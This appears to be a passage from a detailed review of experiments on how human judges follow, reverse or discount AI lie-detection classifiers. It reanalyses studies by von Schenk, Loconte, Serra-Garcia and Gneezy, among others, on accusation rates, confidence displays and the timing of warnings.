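Judges who always saw the label agreed with 87% of the "truthful" labels and 40% of the "deceptive" ones. Von Schenk and colleagues conclude that people follow advice more readily when it doesn't require them to accuse anyone. Judges who had paid to see the label agreed with 94% of the "truthful" labels and 85% of the "deceptive" ones, a difference that was not statistically significant.

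"Deceptive" labels influenced judges more than "truthful" ones did, even though judges agreed with only 40% of the "deceptive" labels and 87% of the "truthful" ones. Agreement is a poor measure of influence because judges can agree with a label without being swayed by it. Judges without advice called 81% of statements truthful, so judges who ignored the labels would agree with about 81% of the "truthful" labels and 19% of the "deceptive" ones. Compared with those figures, a "truthful" label raised agreement by 6 percentage points and a "deceptive" label raised it by 21.

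The "truthful" labels could change fewer verdicts, because few judges wanted to accuse in the first place. A "truthful" label changed the verdict of about 32% of the judges who would otherwise have accused the writer, and a "deceptive" label changed the verdict of about 26% of those who would otherwise have believed the writer. The two kinds of label therefore had roughly equal effect, assuming that unaided judges would have accused equally often in both sets of statements. Most of the apparent scepticism comes from people who ignored the labels and tended to believe what they read.

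A calculation by von Schenk and colleagues supports the same conclusion. When judges could buy the label, about 30% did, and those who received it accused about 60% of the time. If 30% of the group that always saw the label behaved like these buyers, and the other 70% accused at the usual unaided rate of about 20%, the whole group would accuse 32% of the time. The observed rate was 30%. The 2023 working paper repeats the calculation for "deceptive" labels alone, where buyers accused 85% of the time. The expected rate is then 0.3 × 85% + 0.7 × 20%, or about 40%, almost exactly the observed rate.

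On this reading, 70% of the people who saw the label ignored it. The arithmetic fits this reading well but doesn't prove it, because each judge made only one decision. The results would look the same whether a minority followed the label completely or most people gave it a little weight.

### Does the cost of accusing explain the leniency?

The general unwillingness to accuse, then, needs explaining more than any special distrust of "deceptive" labels. Judges called only 19% of the statements lies, even though they knew that half were. In Bond and DePaulo's data, judges usually call about 44% of statements lies.

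Von Schenk and colleagues attribute this to the social consequences of accusing someone. A false accusation gives the accused a reputation for dishonesty, and the accuser may be held accountable for the mistake. People who are bad at detecting lies may therefore do best not to accuse anyone.

The payoffs make this plausible. The classifier's "deceptive" labels were right 63% of the time, so a judge who accepted one would earn about 13 pence more on average than a judge who reversed it. Accepting it would also take £2 from the writer. A judge willing to give up more than about 7 pence to save a stranger £1 would therefore have a reason to reverse the label, even while believing it. With "truthful" labels, accepting both paid better and spared the writer. Judges may have made some of the 195 reversals of "deceptive" labels to spare the writer. If so, their 56% accuracy understates how well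 they could tell lies from truths with the machine's help.

But people are lenient even when an accusation carries no penalty for the accused. Kleinberg and Verschuere's unaided judges labelled only about 23% of statements deceptive, though this figure comes from averaged ratings and is not strictly comparable. In the 2025 experiment by Loconte and colleagues, the instructions mentioned no penalty for the writers either. On a 100-point scale, their judges moved "deceptive" verdicts 19.4 points towards "truthful", but "truthful" verdicts only 5.3 points the other way. Truth-default theory predicts such leniency even without a fine. The fine may have increased it, but measuring by how much would require an experiment that varied only the fine.

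Guilt is an unlikely motive for seeking advice. After judging, participants rated how guilty they would feel if an honest writer lost money because of them. If people bought the label to relieve their conscience, those who expected to feel guiltier should have bought it more often. But the estimated chance of buying differed by only about one percentage point between the lowest and highest possible guilt ratings, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly ten points lower to eight points higher.

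This doesn't rule out guilt as a reason for not accusing. The reported analysis relates guilt to buying the label, but a social deterrent to accusing should affect whom people accuse and which "deceptive" labels they reject. Participants also gave their ratings after learning whether their judgment had been correct, which may have affected their answers. Buying was predicted by the beliefs that the program outperformed the average human, that it outperformed the judge, and that its accusations were seldom false. The last belief would matter both to someone worried about harming honest writers and to someone who only wanted the 50 pence.

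Nils Köbis, the behavioural scientist who was the study's senior author, warns in Neuroscience News' *AI Increases Lie Accusations, Changing How We Trust and Detect Deception* that AI could give accusers an excuse to hide behind. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025) tested whether other people would accept such an excuse for a different kind of harmful choice. Some participants could either keep 100 points or keep 60 and leave 40 for a charity. Another 633 people could then spend up to 20 of their own points on fining them.

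They spent an average of 5.4 points to punish a selfish choice made without advice, 4.3 points if the person had received advice to be selfish, and 6.1 points if the person had ignored advice to be generous. The fines were the same whether the advice came from a language model or a human, although selfish people who had followed the model seemed more responsible. If accusations work similarly, citing a machine would reduce the accuser's blame by about a fifth, as would citing a colleague, and accusing someone the machine had cleared would increase it.

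Blame from others can't explain much of the judges' behavior in the lie-detection experiment, because judges and writers were anonymous and never met. At most, judges could use the label to justify an accusation to themselves. Judges who always saw the label could do this too, and most of them still declined to accuse.

### People who ask for the label

Only 31% of the judges who could buy the label for 5 pence did so, even though the tool beats human judgment. Buyers who received the label were right 58% of the time, compared with 49% for people who asked for it and were refused. With a 50-pence bonus at stake, that nine-point difference was worth an average of 4.5 pence, slightly less than the label cost.

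These 160 buyers raise the concern that people follow the label too readily, the opposite of the concern about overrides. They followed it 88% of the time and accused 58% of the writers they judged. People who asked for the label but were refused accused only 28%. Requests were granted at random, so comparing the two groups isolates the label's effect.

Many of the additional accusations were false. The buyers made 93 accusations and 93 correct judgments. Both totals include the liars they caught. The remaining accusations were against honest writers, and the remaining correct judgments were of honest writers they believed, so the buyers accused exactly as many honest writers as they believed. Half of the honest writers they judged therefore lost money, compared with 31% of those judged by people who asked and were refused.

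The buyers also caught about two thirds of the lies, while people who were refused the label caught a quarter. A pilot experiment in 2022 gave similar results. Each judge in the pilot rated four statements instead of one, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Sample Project*. *Lie detection algorithms attract few users but vastly increase accusation rates* (2022), the first preprint on the project, reports that among people who used the tool, false accusations rose by 18 percentage points and missed lies fell by 36 points.

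In the withheld treatment, people who asked for advice and were refused accused 28% of writers, and those who never asked accused 21%. The difference narrowly misses statistical significance (*p* = 0.07). Von Schenk and colleagues conclude that people who seek advice are not more accusatory by nature, which is slightly too strong because a modest difference in temperament remains possible. Such a difference could not account for the jump from 28% to 58%.

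Whether the buyers relied on the classifier too much depends on how much weight false accusations get relative to overall accuracy. For accuracy, they should have followed it even more often, since they had no evident skill at spotting its errors. But following it meant accusing nearly half of all honest writers of lying, and nobody had warned the buyers about that error rate. Because half the statements were lies, the lies they caught made up for the false accusations. If one statement in twenty were a lie and the buyers' detection rates stayed the same, only about 7% of their accusations would be correct.

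People will also follow a machine that is less accurate than they are. Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, used transcripts of a 1950s television show in which three contestants all claim to be the same person. Participants guessed which one was telling the truth, then saw an AI's guess and could switch to it. When the AI was right only one time in five, worse than picking a contestant at random, participants who did not know its record ended up less accurate than they had been on their own. Telling them the record prevented the loss. An AI that was right 60% of the time improved their accuracy whether or not they knew its record. Bhattacharya and colleagues attribute the misplaced trust to high expectations of AI, which only the more accurate AI met.

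Letting people choose whether to consult the classifier gave a worse result than showing it to everyone. Compared with the group without advice, the group that always saw the classifier's label accused 54 more liars and 3 more honest writers. The group that could pay to see the label accused 43 more liars and 21 more honest writers. The two groups made almost the same number of accusations, but in the group that could pay, a disproportionate share came from the minority who followed the label closely. With samples of this size, the difference in false accusations could be due to chance.

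Wider use of the classifier would increase the number of accusations. In a simulation in the 2023 working paper, more than half of all writers are accused once 90% of judges consult it. Köbis finds judges' willingness to follow the classifier alarming and urges policymakers to reconsider using such tools for decisions like granting asylum. Von Schenk and colleagues also see a possible benefit, since people may lie less if they expect to be caught. Their experiment could not show this because the writers had finished before the judging began.

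The paper lists two further limits. The experiment tested only one price, and a free tool might attract more users who each took it less seriously. Effects on trust would also build up over years of accusations, which a four-minute online task cannot capture. Each judge made only one decision and learned afterwards whether it was right, so the experiment can't show whether practice would have made them trust the classifier more or less.

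## Telling judges how accurate and how confident the machine is

Kleinberg and Verschuere's judges, like those of von Schenk and colleagues, knew little about the programs they overruled. One obvious remedy is to tell judges how often the program is right and how confident it is about each statement. Loconte and colleagues did both in an experiment published as a preprint in 2025 and in *Computers in Human Behavior* in 2026. Judges stayed closer to the classifications of a program with a high accuracy figure than to those of one with a low figure, but they were still much less accurate than the better program alone.

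The paper is better known for concluding that people resist an accusation more when the program is more confident about it. The evidence for this is weak because the paper's measure of resistance would rise with the program's confidence even among judges who ignored the program.

### An invented lie detector

The 406 statements, half of them deceptive, described having surgery, being in a car accident, causing one, or missing a deadline at work. The deceptive statements contained embedded lies, which are false details inside a largely true story. Before each statement, judges read why the writer might have lied, for example to get extra compensation from a health insurer. According to truth-default theory, a hint like this should make people more suspicious than usual.

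Loconte and colleagues invented the verdicts that judges believed came from a lie-detection algorithm. The verdicts were right 54% of the time for one group of judges (the weak program) and 89% of the time for the other (the strong program). Judges knew the figure for their own program. Of the 493 participants, the researchers excluded 52 who couldn't recall this figure afterwards, 66 who failed a check on whether they were following instructions, and two who kept giving identical responses, leaving 373.

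The program's verdict appeared as a position on a slider, which the analysis converts to a scale from 0 (certainly deceptive) to 100 (certainly truthful), the reverse of Kleinberg and Verschuere's scale. The distance from the midpoint showed the program's confidence, in five levels from "indecisive" (within ten points of the middle) to "very confident" (within ten points of either end). Each judge rated ten statements, two at each confidence level, on a second slider that started at the midpoint and could move anywhere.

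Loconte and colleagues assigned the confidence levels at random, which let them separate the effect of confidence from everything else about a statement. A very confident verdict was therefore no more likely to be right than an indecisive one, so the confidence scores couldn't help anyone find the program's errors.

Every judge saw both an accuracy figure and confidence scores, so the experiment can show how people respond to a high figure compared with a low one, but not whether having this information improves their judgments. Loconte and colleagues suggest that transparency can discourage people from blindly following an accusation, but testing that would require a comparison group that saw only the labels.

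### Closer to the stronger program, but still below it

The paper's main measure is the deviation score:

deviation = judge's rating − program's score

If the program scores a statement 20 and the judge scores it 45, the deviation is +25. A positive deviation means that the judge rated the statement as more truthful than the program did.

| | Weak program | Strong program | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
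| Average deviation from "deceptive" verdicts | +21.8 | +17.0 | +19.4 |
| Average deviation from "truthful" verdicts | −7.8 | −2.7 | −5.3 |
| AUC, program alone | 0.54 | 0.90 | |
| AUC, judges with the program | 0.57 | 0.76 | |

Judges moved "deceptive" verdicts much further than "truthful" ones. Either a special distrust of accusations or a general lean towards "truthful" could produce this pattern. If judges pull every score towards the midpoint and then add a few points for honesty, the two movements add up for "deceptive" verdicts and partly cancel for "truthful" ones. With an average pull of about 12 points and a lean of 7, the deviations would be +19 for "deceptive" verdicts and −5 for "truthful" ones, almost exactly the observed values.

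The "indecisive" verdicts provide a check on this, because judges had little room to pull those scores toward the middle. Across both programs and both labels, judges rated these statements 7 points more truthful than the program did.

By the same calculation, judges gave more weight to a program when the accuracy figure led them to believe it was better, but they were just as inclined to believe the writers. The lean towards believing the writers was 7 points with either program, while the pull towards the midpoint was about 15 points with the weak program and 10 with the strong one.

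The strong program's AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.76 when judges used it, a highly significant drop. With the weak program, the change from 0.54 to 0.57 was not significant (*p* = 0.06, against a threshold of 0.01 that Loconte and colleagues had set). The judges paired with the strong program did worse than the program did alone, but almost certainly better than they would have done without it. Hardly any group of unaided judges comes near an AUC of 0.76, although the experiment included no such group to confirm this.

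In their discussion, Loconte and colleagues call these AUC values accuracy, and Setionago reports that the judges achieved a detection rate of 76%. The program's AUC does equal its accuracy, apart from sampling error, because its confidence was random. When a truth and a lie got the same label, either was equally likely to have the higher score. The judges' share of correct labels, however, was probably lower than 76%. Kleinberg and Verschuere's classifier had an AUC of 0.75 but an accuracy of 69%. If the judges' ratings of lies and truths followed bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.76 would also correspond to an accuracy of at most about 69%.

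Loconte and colleagues correctly infer from the drop in AUC that judges must have reversed some labels as well as softened the scores. If judges had kept every label and only changed how extreme their scores were, the AUC would have stayed near 0.89. Even if they had given their most extreme scores exactly where the program was wrong, the AUC could not have fallen below about 0.79.

The paper does not report how many labels judges reversed, but a rough minimum can be estimated. If judges could not tell which labels were wrong, reversing one in six would have lowered accuracy with the strong program from 89% to 76%, and reversing one in four would have lowered it to 69%. To avoid a loss, they would have had to reverse wrong labels at about eight times the rate of right ones, compared with about 1.2 times for the weak program. Overruling by judges with no skill would therefore have reduced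 accuracy much more with the strong program than with the weak one.

### Did judges reject confident accusations?

The deviation scores grew steadily with the program's confidence. From "indecisive" to "very confident", the average deviation rose by 26 points for "deceptive" verdicts and moved 25 points in the other direction for "truthful" ones. Loconte and colleagues conclude that judges tended to reject the program's verdicts more when it was more confident. In the thesis *Opportunities and Challenges of Automated Verbal Deception Detection* (2026), Loconte likewise writes of "human aversion to AI judgments".

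But a judge who never looked at the program and left the slider at 50 every time would appear, by this measure, to reject very confident accusations about nine times as strongly as indecisive ones. An indecisive accusation has a score of about 45, so the deviation is 5. A very confident accusation has a score of about 5, so the deviation is 45.

The same problem affects judges who do follow the program, as long as they don't follow it all the way. If *f* is the fraction of the program's distance from the midpoint that a judge adopts, then:

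judge's rating = 50 + lean + *f* × (program's score − 50)

deviation = lean + (1 − *f*) × (50 − program's score)

For any *f* below 1, a judge's rating deviates further from an accusation as the program becomes more confident. A judge with *f* = 0.5 and no lean would answer a score of 45 with 47.5, a deviation of 2.5 points. The same judge would answer a score of 5 with 27.5, which is far more accusatory but deviates by 22.5 points. Somebody who agrees that a writer is lying but is only fairly sure would also count as resisting a very confident program.

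The judges' own ratings are a better guide. Adding the average deviations in the paper's supplement to the middle of each confidence range gives approximate values:

| Program's confidence | "Deceptive": program's score | Judges, weak program | Judges, strong program | "Truthful": program's score | Judges, weak program | Judges, strong program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indecisive | 45 | 51 | 53 | 55 | 61 | 63 |
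| Poorly confident | 35.5 | 51 | 47 | 64.5 | 65 | 69 |
| Moderately confident | 25.5 | 47 | 40 | 74.5 | 64 | 71 |
| Confident | 15.5 | 43 | 41 | 84.5 | 72 | 76 |
| Very confident | 5 | 45 | 31 | 95 | 72 | 80 |

With the strong program, judges' average rating of an accused writer fell from 53 to 31 as the program's confidence rose. On average, judges were slightly inclined to believe a writer after a hesitant accusation and clearly inclined to disbelieve one after a confident accusation, so they were not rejecting confident accusations. Their ratings changed less than the program's score did, by about 22 points when the score changed by 40. The ratings changed no more for "truthful" verdicts, rising by 17 points.

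With the weak program, confidence made much less difference to the ratings of accused writers, which fell only from 51 to 45 as confidence rose. This was the closest the judges came to resisting the machine, and it was reasonable. Read as probabilities, the confidence scores implied that the program was right about 75% of the time on average, but the judges knew it was right only 54% of the time. Anyone who compared the two figures had good reason to discount the high scores. Since half the statements were lies and confidence was random, the best estimate after any accusation by the weak program was a 46% chance that the writer was honest, which is close to the judges' average rating of 45 after its most confident accusations.

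By the same standard, the judges trusted the strong program far too little. When it accused a writer of lying, there was only an 11% chance that the writer was honest, whatever the stated confidence, yet the judges' ratings averaged about 42. The paper's title, *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, fits these judges in that they should have accepted more accusations. But this was especially true of the low-confidence accusations, which were just as likely to be right as the confident ones and which the judges believed even less.

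Loconte and colleagues also analysed the size of the deviations regardless of direction. From the lowest to the highest confidence level, the average size rose by about 13 points for "deceptive" verdicts but by less than 2 points, which was not significant, for "truthful" ones. The objection about the midpoint doesn't explain this difference, because a judge who always chose the midpoint would show an equal rise for both. However, the general lean towards "truthful" probably explains part of it, since it widens the gap between judge and program after a "deceptive" verdict and narrows it after a "truthful" one. Counting how often judges reversed the program's label at each confidence level would test the claim more directly, and the data for this are public.

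Loconte and colleagues predicted that confidence would matter only for the strong program, where it would bring judges closer to the verdict. They found a small three-way interaction, in which the effect of confidence depended on both the program's accuracy and its verdict, but it was no longer significant when they restored the 120 excluded people. (The reported statistics imply that *p* was then about 0.02, which misses their strict threshold but passes the usual 0.05.) They take this as a sign that attention mattered, which seems plausible because many of the restored people could not remember how accurate their program was supposed to be. With these people included, judges still deviated more from "deceptive" verdicts, and the accuracy figure still had a general effect.

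The lack of incentives also limits what the results can show. Judges received £1.80 however well they did, and their instructions mentioned no consequences for the writers. Loconte and colleagues suggest that concern about falsely accusing someone may have made judges reluctant to accuse, as it may have in the study where von Schenk and colleagues attached a fine to each accusation. In this study nobody stood to lose anything, so any such concern must have come from habit. Real consequences might make people more reluctant to accuse, and payment for correct answers might make them follow a program that is 89% accurate more closely.

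### When the confidence score means something

In other tasks, people usually treat a machine's confidence as a sign that it is right. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, measured this belief in 200 people. Participants briefly watched moving dots, saw an AI's guess about which colour was more numerous, and judged whether the guess was correct. The numbers of dots were in fact equal, so only the AI's stated confidence could help. Li and Steyvers describe a participant's belief with this equation, where log odds means the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*):

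log odds that the AI is right = *b* + *w* × log odds of its stated confidence

Here *b* is general trust in the AI and *w* is the weight on its confidence (not the share of right reversals). At the start, *w* averaged 0.69, so participants expected a more confident AI to be right more often. Their general trust was also high, and they took a stated confidence of 50% to mean about a 65% chance of being right. It would be odd if people expected a more confident lie detector to be right less often, and the reconstructed ratings suggest that they don't.

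Participants learned after each of 50 trials whether they had judged correctly, which let them correct for a misleading AI. With an overconfident AI, their accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten trials to 87% in the last ten. When high confidence meant that the AI was probably wrong, accuracy rose only from 42% to 69%, and 44% of participants never learned the pattern. Reviewers of a lie detector would seldom get such feedback, because usually nobody can tell them that day which travellers or claimants were lying. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) cites a study by Rechkemmer and Yin in which people's acceptance of advice depended more on the accuracy they had observed than on the confidence stated with the advice. Loconte and colleagues' judges had no chance to observe the machine's accuracy.

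Without help, few people notice when an AI's confidence scores are wrong. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024), 126 people guessed which city a photograph showed, then saw the suggestion of an AI that was right 70% of the time. The AI's stated confidence averaged 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. Only 29% of those with the underconfident AI (60%) and 26% of those with the overconfident one (80%) noticed the mismatch. The AI's advice raised people's accuracy by 11.9 percentage points when its average confidence matched its accuracy, but by only 6.5 points when its confidence was too low and 7.2 points when it was too high.

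Li, Yang and colleagues then told another 126 people whether their AI was over- or underconfident and gave them feedback on each practice answer. About three quarters now recognised the problem, and they followed fewer of the overconfident AI's mistakes. But they also distrusted its predictions in general and rejected more of its correct advice, so their final accuracy did not improve significantly. Showing judges an accuracy figure of 54% beside a very confident accusation gives them a similar warning, and could also lead them to distrust the program and reject correct advice if it were more accurate than it appeared.

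Showing a machine's confidence helps most when it is high for right answers and low for wrong ones. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, gave 184 people logic puzzles and advice from a simulated AI that was right half the time. When the AI's confidence matched its correctness, the advice raised accuracy by 20 percentage points. When the pattern was reversed, the gain was 2 points. Participants tended to accept confident advice in both cases, even when it was wrong. No real lie detector's confidence could match its correctness so closely, since in Kleinberg and Verschuere's data the classifier was still wrong on roughly a fifth of the statements outside its uncertain range.

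Realistic confidence scores may change which advice people accept without improving their decisions. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* describes an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which people followed high-confidence recommendations more often than low-confidence ones, as intended. Their decisions did not improve, because the cases that were hard for the AI were also hard for them. The same problem is likely in lie detection. Unaided judges were right about half the time on the statements that were hardest for Kleinberg and Verschuere's classifier, so a reviewer who saw a low confidence score would know to doubt the program but would not have a better answer.

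*Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) sets out Corvelo Benz and Gomez-Rodriguez's argument that an ordinary confidence score can mislead people who have information the program lacks. Suppose a lie detector is right on 80% of the statements to which it attaches 80% confidence. Among those statements, it may be right 90% of the time when a knowledgeable reader finds the story plausible and 50% of the time when the reader spots something odd. The 80% score is correct on average, but too low for the first group and too high for the second. To be useful to this reader, the score would have to take the reader's own confidence into account.

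People do not always respond to the machine's confidence either. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions together with AI systems, the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched to its answer.

A stated accuracy figure seems to have a more dependable effect on how far people follow a machine, but people still miss much of the accuracy they could gain. In an experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants knew that the AI had been right about 76% of the time. They answered 37.0% of questions correctly alone and 49.8% after seeing the AI's answers, which closed only a third of the gap between their accuracy and the AI's. With explanations of the AI's answers, accuracy was 48.8%, although participants had become more confident.

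### Belief in one's own skill

People have less reason to follow an accurate program if they think they are better at the task. After the ten judgments, Loconte and colleagues asked each judge to compare their performance with the program's on a scale where 5 meant equal and 10 meant that the judge was better. Judges with the strong program, which was right 89% of the time, rated themselves slightly better than it on average, at 5.95. Those with the weak program gave themselves an average of 6.51.

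Judges who rated themselves higher also deviated further from the program, but the correlation was 0.34, which accounts for only about 12% of the differences between judges. The direction of cause is also uncertain. Judges gave these ratings at the end, so someone who had disagreed with the program throughout may have then concluded that it was poor, rather than disagreeing because of a prior belief. When Loconte and colleagues added the ratings to their main analysis, the effects of the program's confidence and accuracy hardly changed. Self-belief may therefore explain why some people disagree more than others, but not the pattern across confidence levels.

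The judges rated the average human slightly higher than themselves on the same scale, at 6.06 against the strong program and 6.67 against the weak one. In the preprint's abstract, people overestimate "their own" abilities, but the abstract of the published version by Loconte and colleagues has "humans'" instead, which fits these ratings better.

Fernandes, Jonauskaite and colleagues (2023), in *Individual differences in self-reported lie detection abilities*, found something similar among French-speaking students. In their first survey of 487 people, 82% said they could tell when somebody was lying, and 55% thought they would be right more than half the time. In a second survey of 386 students, the average self-rating was again above chance. *Face-to-Face Lying* cites research in which people also rate their lie detection above average. For overrides, though, the comparison with the machine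 matters more than the comparison with other people.

*The accuracy-confidence correlation in the detection of deception* (DePaulo, Charlton and colleagues, 1997) found practically no link between judges' confidence and their accuracy, with a correlation of 0.04 across 18 samples, as did Aamodt and Custer. But more confident judges were more inclined to call statements truthful, whether or not they were. If this holds for reviewers, the most confident would tend to dismiss the most accusations. The link between confidence and leniency is uncertain, however, because in *Power and lie detection* more confident judges were less inclined to believe what they heard.

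Loconte and colleagues propose telling people how poor they are at detecting lies. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) tested a similar idea in *Knowing About Knowing*, with 249 people who answered logic questions with an AI's advice. Participants who overestimated their own performance relied on the AI too little. Some participants then took a tutorial that gave them the correct answers to practice questions and explained their mistakes. The tutorial made their self-ratings more realistic, and those who had overestimated themselves became better at telling when to follow the AI. But those who had underestimated themselves became worse at this, and their accuracy fell. The researchers suggest that the tutorial may have left these participants feeling superior to the AI. Across all participants, the improvement in accuracy was not statistically significant.

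## Warnings shown before or after watching a video

People may take a classifier's verdict more seriously if they see it before forming their own opinion. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2025) tested this in *Improving Human Deception Detection Using Algorithmic Feedback*, using clips from a British game show in which contestants often broke their promises. Viewers who saw a classifier's warnings before the clips judged 64% of the flagged contestants correctly, compared with 55% for viewers who saw the warnings afterwards and 52% for viewers who saw none. The warnings were right 75% of the time.

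### Promises on *Golden Balls*

In the last round of *Golden Balls*, which ran from 2007 to 2009, two contestants each secretly chose to "split" or "steal" a prize that averaged more than £13,000. If both split, they shared it. If only one stole, that person took everything, and if both stole, neither got anything. Stealing therefore doubled a contestant's winnings against someone who split and made no difference against someone who stole.

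The contestants first talked to each other for about 20 seconds. Almost all of them said they would split, but 46% then stole. Guessing who would steal therefore mostly meant guessing whose promise was false.

Serra-Garcia and Gneezy had usable recordings of 430 contestants. Facial-analysis software scored each contestant for six emotions, such as anger and happiness, and tracked the eyes, eyebrows and mouth. Because of the show's camera work and lighting, the software could read only 56% of the frames on average. The classifier also used the pitch and loudness of the voice, the number of words and how positive the words were, the kinds of promise the contestant made, the contestant's age and gender, and the size of the prize. It was a series of small decision trees, each built to focus on the contestants the earlier trees had misclassified. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy trained it on 302 contestants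 and tested it on the other 128.

Some of these inputs have nothing to do with lying. The size of the prize influenced the predictions more than any other listed feature of the contestants or the game, and older contestants stole less often. The classifier was therefore partly predicting who would give in to temptation. That is legitimate in a guessing game, but at a border it would mean treating young travellers with more suspicion than older ones.

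Contestants who made more than the median number of explicit, unconditional promises were 43% less likely to steal. Smiles were much less informative. On the software's scale from 0 to 1, happiness averaged 0.20 among people who split and 0.18 among people who stole, a difference that was not statistically significant. Yet in *How AI Can Help Stop the Spread of Misinformation*, UC San Diego's press release about the study, Serra-Garcia gives happiness as an example of a sign of honesty.

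### Viewers against the classifier

In the first experiment, 615 people each watched 20 clips and estimated the chance, from 0 to 100, that a contestant had stolen or split. An estimate on the right side of 50 counted as correct. One randomly chosen estimate determined whether the viewer received a $5 bonus, under a rule that made honest estimates the best strategy.

| | Accuracy | AUC | Stealers recognised | Splitters recognised |
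|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viewers | 53.5% | 0.53 | about 45% | about 60% |
| Classifier | 65.6% | 0.71 | 65% | 66% |

The last two columns follow from the error rates that Serra-Garcia and Gneezy report. The viewers' figures are close to Bond and DePaulo's averages for lies and truths.

Serra-Garcia and Gneezy describe the viewers as slightly better than chance, which is true if chance means 50%. But 54% of the contestants split, so a viewer who answered "split" every time would have done just as well. In the classifier's test set, 57% split, so the classifier beat that rule by about nine points. The press release reports 74% for the algorithm against 51% to 53% for people, which makes the contrast look larger. According to Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's 2023 working paper of the same title, the 74% applies only to the contestants about whom the classifier was most certain.

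Feedback did not help the 159 viewers who learned after each guess what the contestant had really done. They were right 51.8% of the time, compared with 54.1% for the 456 who never found out, but the difference was not significant. Their estimates also did not become significantly more informative as they watched more clips. Twenty clips gave them little practice, and the signs that separated stealers from splitters were faint and scattered over many features, so they had little chance of discovering those signs from one outcome at a time.

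### Four flags in twenty clips

In the second experiment, Serra-Garcia and Gneezy flagged only predictions that gave a contestant more than a 70% chance of stealing or of splitting. All 597 participants watched the same 20 clips. A control group of 204 saw no flags. Another 202 saw each flag before the clip, and 191 saw it after the clip, on the screen where they entered their estimate.

Each participant in the two flag groups saw four flags. Two marked a contestant as very likely to steal and two as very unlikely to, and three of the four were right. Participants knew that the flags came from an algorithm trained on faces and speech, but not how often it was right. Eight clips qualified for a flag, and different participants saw flags on different halves of the eight, so Serra-Garcia and Gneezy could compare reactions to the same clip with and without a flag.

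| | No flags | Flags before | Flags after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of stealing, "unlikely to steal" clips | 37.4% | 26.7% | 36.3% |
| Estimated chance of stealing, "likely to steal" clips | 43.7% | 64.7% | 52.5% |
| Accuracy, "unlikely to steal" clips | 62.7% | 66.6% | 62.6% |
| Accuracy, "likely to steal" clips | 40.7% | 60.9% | 46.9% |
| Accuracy, all flagged clips | 51.7% | 63.8% | 54.8% |
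| AUC, flagged clips | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Accuracy, clips without flags | 55.0% | 58.1% | 55.6% |

(The control group's figures are for the same clips without flags, and the accuracy for all flagged clips is the average of the two rows above it.)

Without flags, viewers rated contestants whom the classifier predicted would steal as only six points more likely to steal than the other contestants. Flags shown before the video widened this gap to 38 points, and flags shown afterward widened it to 16. Only the flags shown before the video produced a significant gain in accuracy.

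Nearly all of that gain came from flags that warned of stealing. Viewers already tended to believe contestants, so a flag that matched this belief could change few answers. Whether the flag came before or after the video made a significant difference to accuracy only when it warned of stealing.

Part of the early group's advantage was probably luck. Its members were three points more accurate than the control group even on clips without flags, and they had this lead before the first flag appeared. Subtracting those three points leaves a gain of about nine points from the early flags.

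People who saw the flags before watching a video were still less accurate than the classifier. They were right on 64% of the flagged clips, whereas simply repeating the flags would have been right on 75%. Seeing the flags first closed about half of the 23-point gap between unaided viewers and the classifier.

The shortfall in accuracy gives a rough estimate of how often viewers reversed a flag. If they could not tell right flags from wrong ones, only a quarter of their reversals were right, and accuracy fell by half a point for every percentage point of flags they reversed. On that assumption, the early group, with 64% accuracy, reversed about 22% of the flags, and the late group, with 55%, reversed about 40%. Viewers who saw no flags would have disagreed with 47% of them by chance.

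On average, the early group's estimates were close to the true rates. Across the classifier's extreme predictions in the test set, 64% of the contestants it marked as likely to steal did steal, and viewers who saw that flag before watching put the chance at 65%. Of the contestants marked as unlikely to steal, 21% stole, and viewers put the chance at 27%. The group lost accuracy because individual estimates varied widely around these averages, and some fell on the wrong side of 50%.

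### Why the order might matter

In principle, the order should not matter, because both groups had the same clip and the same flag when they answered. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy had predicted a difference because of confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that fits an existing belief and to read ambiguous evidence as supporting it. A viewer who has just read that a contestant will probably steal may see a sideways glance as shifty, while one who has not yet seen the flag may put the glance down to nerves, decide that the contestant is honest, and then discount the flag when it appears.

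Participants' explanations fit this account. When asked how they had judged the flagged clips, 71% of the early group said they had trusted the algorithm or combined its prediction with their own view, compared with 35% of the late group. In the late group, 40% said they had relied only on their own belief, compared with 17% of the early group.

Such reports are not entirely reliable. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) asked 278 people to rate products after reading an AI summary of customer reviews and some of the reviews themselves. The summary changed opinions more when it came first, but participants consistently called the reviews more helpful, even when the summary had influenced them more.

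The evidence on confidence is suggestive, but the differences are small. The late group believed it had judged 60.6% of the clips correctly and the early group 57.7%, a difference of about half a clip in twenty. The control group fell between them at 58.9%. Timing did not significantly change how accurate people thought the flags were, but the small difference in self-assessment was enough to change how they compared themselves with the flags. The early group rated the flags slightly above its own judgment, whereas the late group rated itself above the stealing flags and only just below the others. Everyone answered these questions at the end, so the late group's confidence may have resulted from relying on its own judgment rather than caused it to do so.

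*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* includes a small analysis of 206 cases, from 27 people, in which the person's first answer differed from the AI's. Confidence was measured on a five-point scale before people saw the AI's advice, and each additional point was associated with 42% lower odds of switching to the AI's answer. This supports the idea that a firm first opinion makes people resist advice, although people may also have been more confident for good reasons that the analysis did not capture.

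Laziness is a less likely explanation. If early flags had let people avoid judging the clips themselves, the early group should have spent less time on each clip. The early group spent an average of 36.5 seconds per clip and the late group 38.2 seconds, which is not a significant difference, and both times are well above the required 20 seconds.

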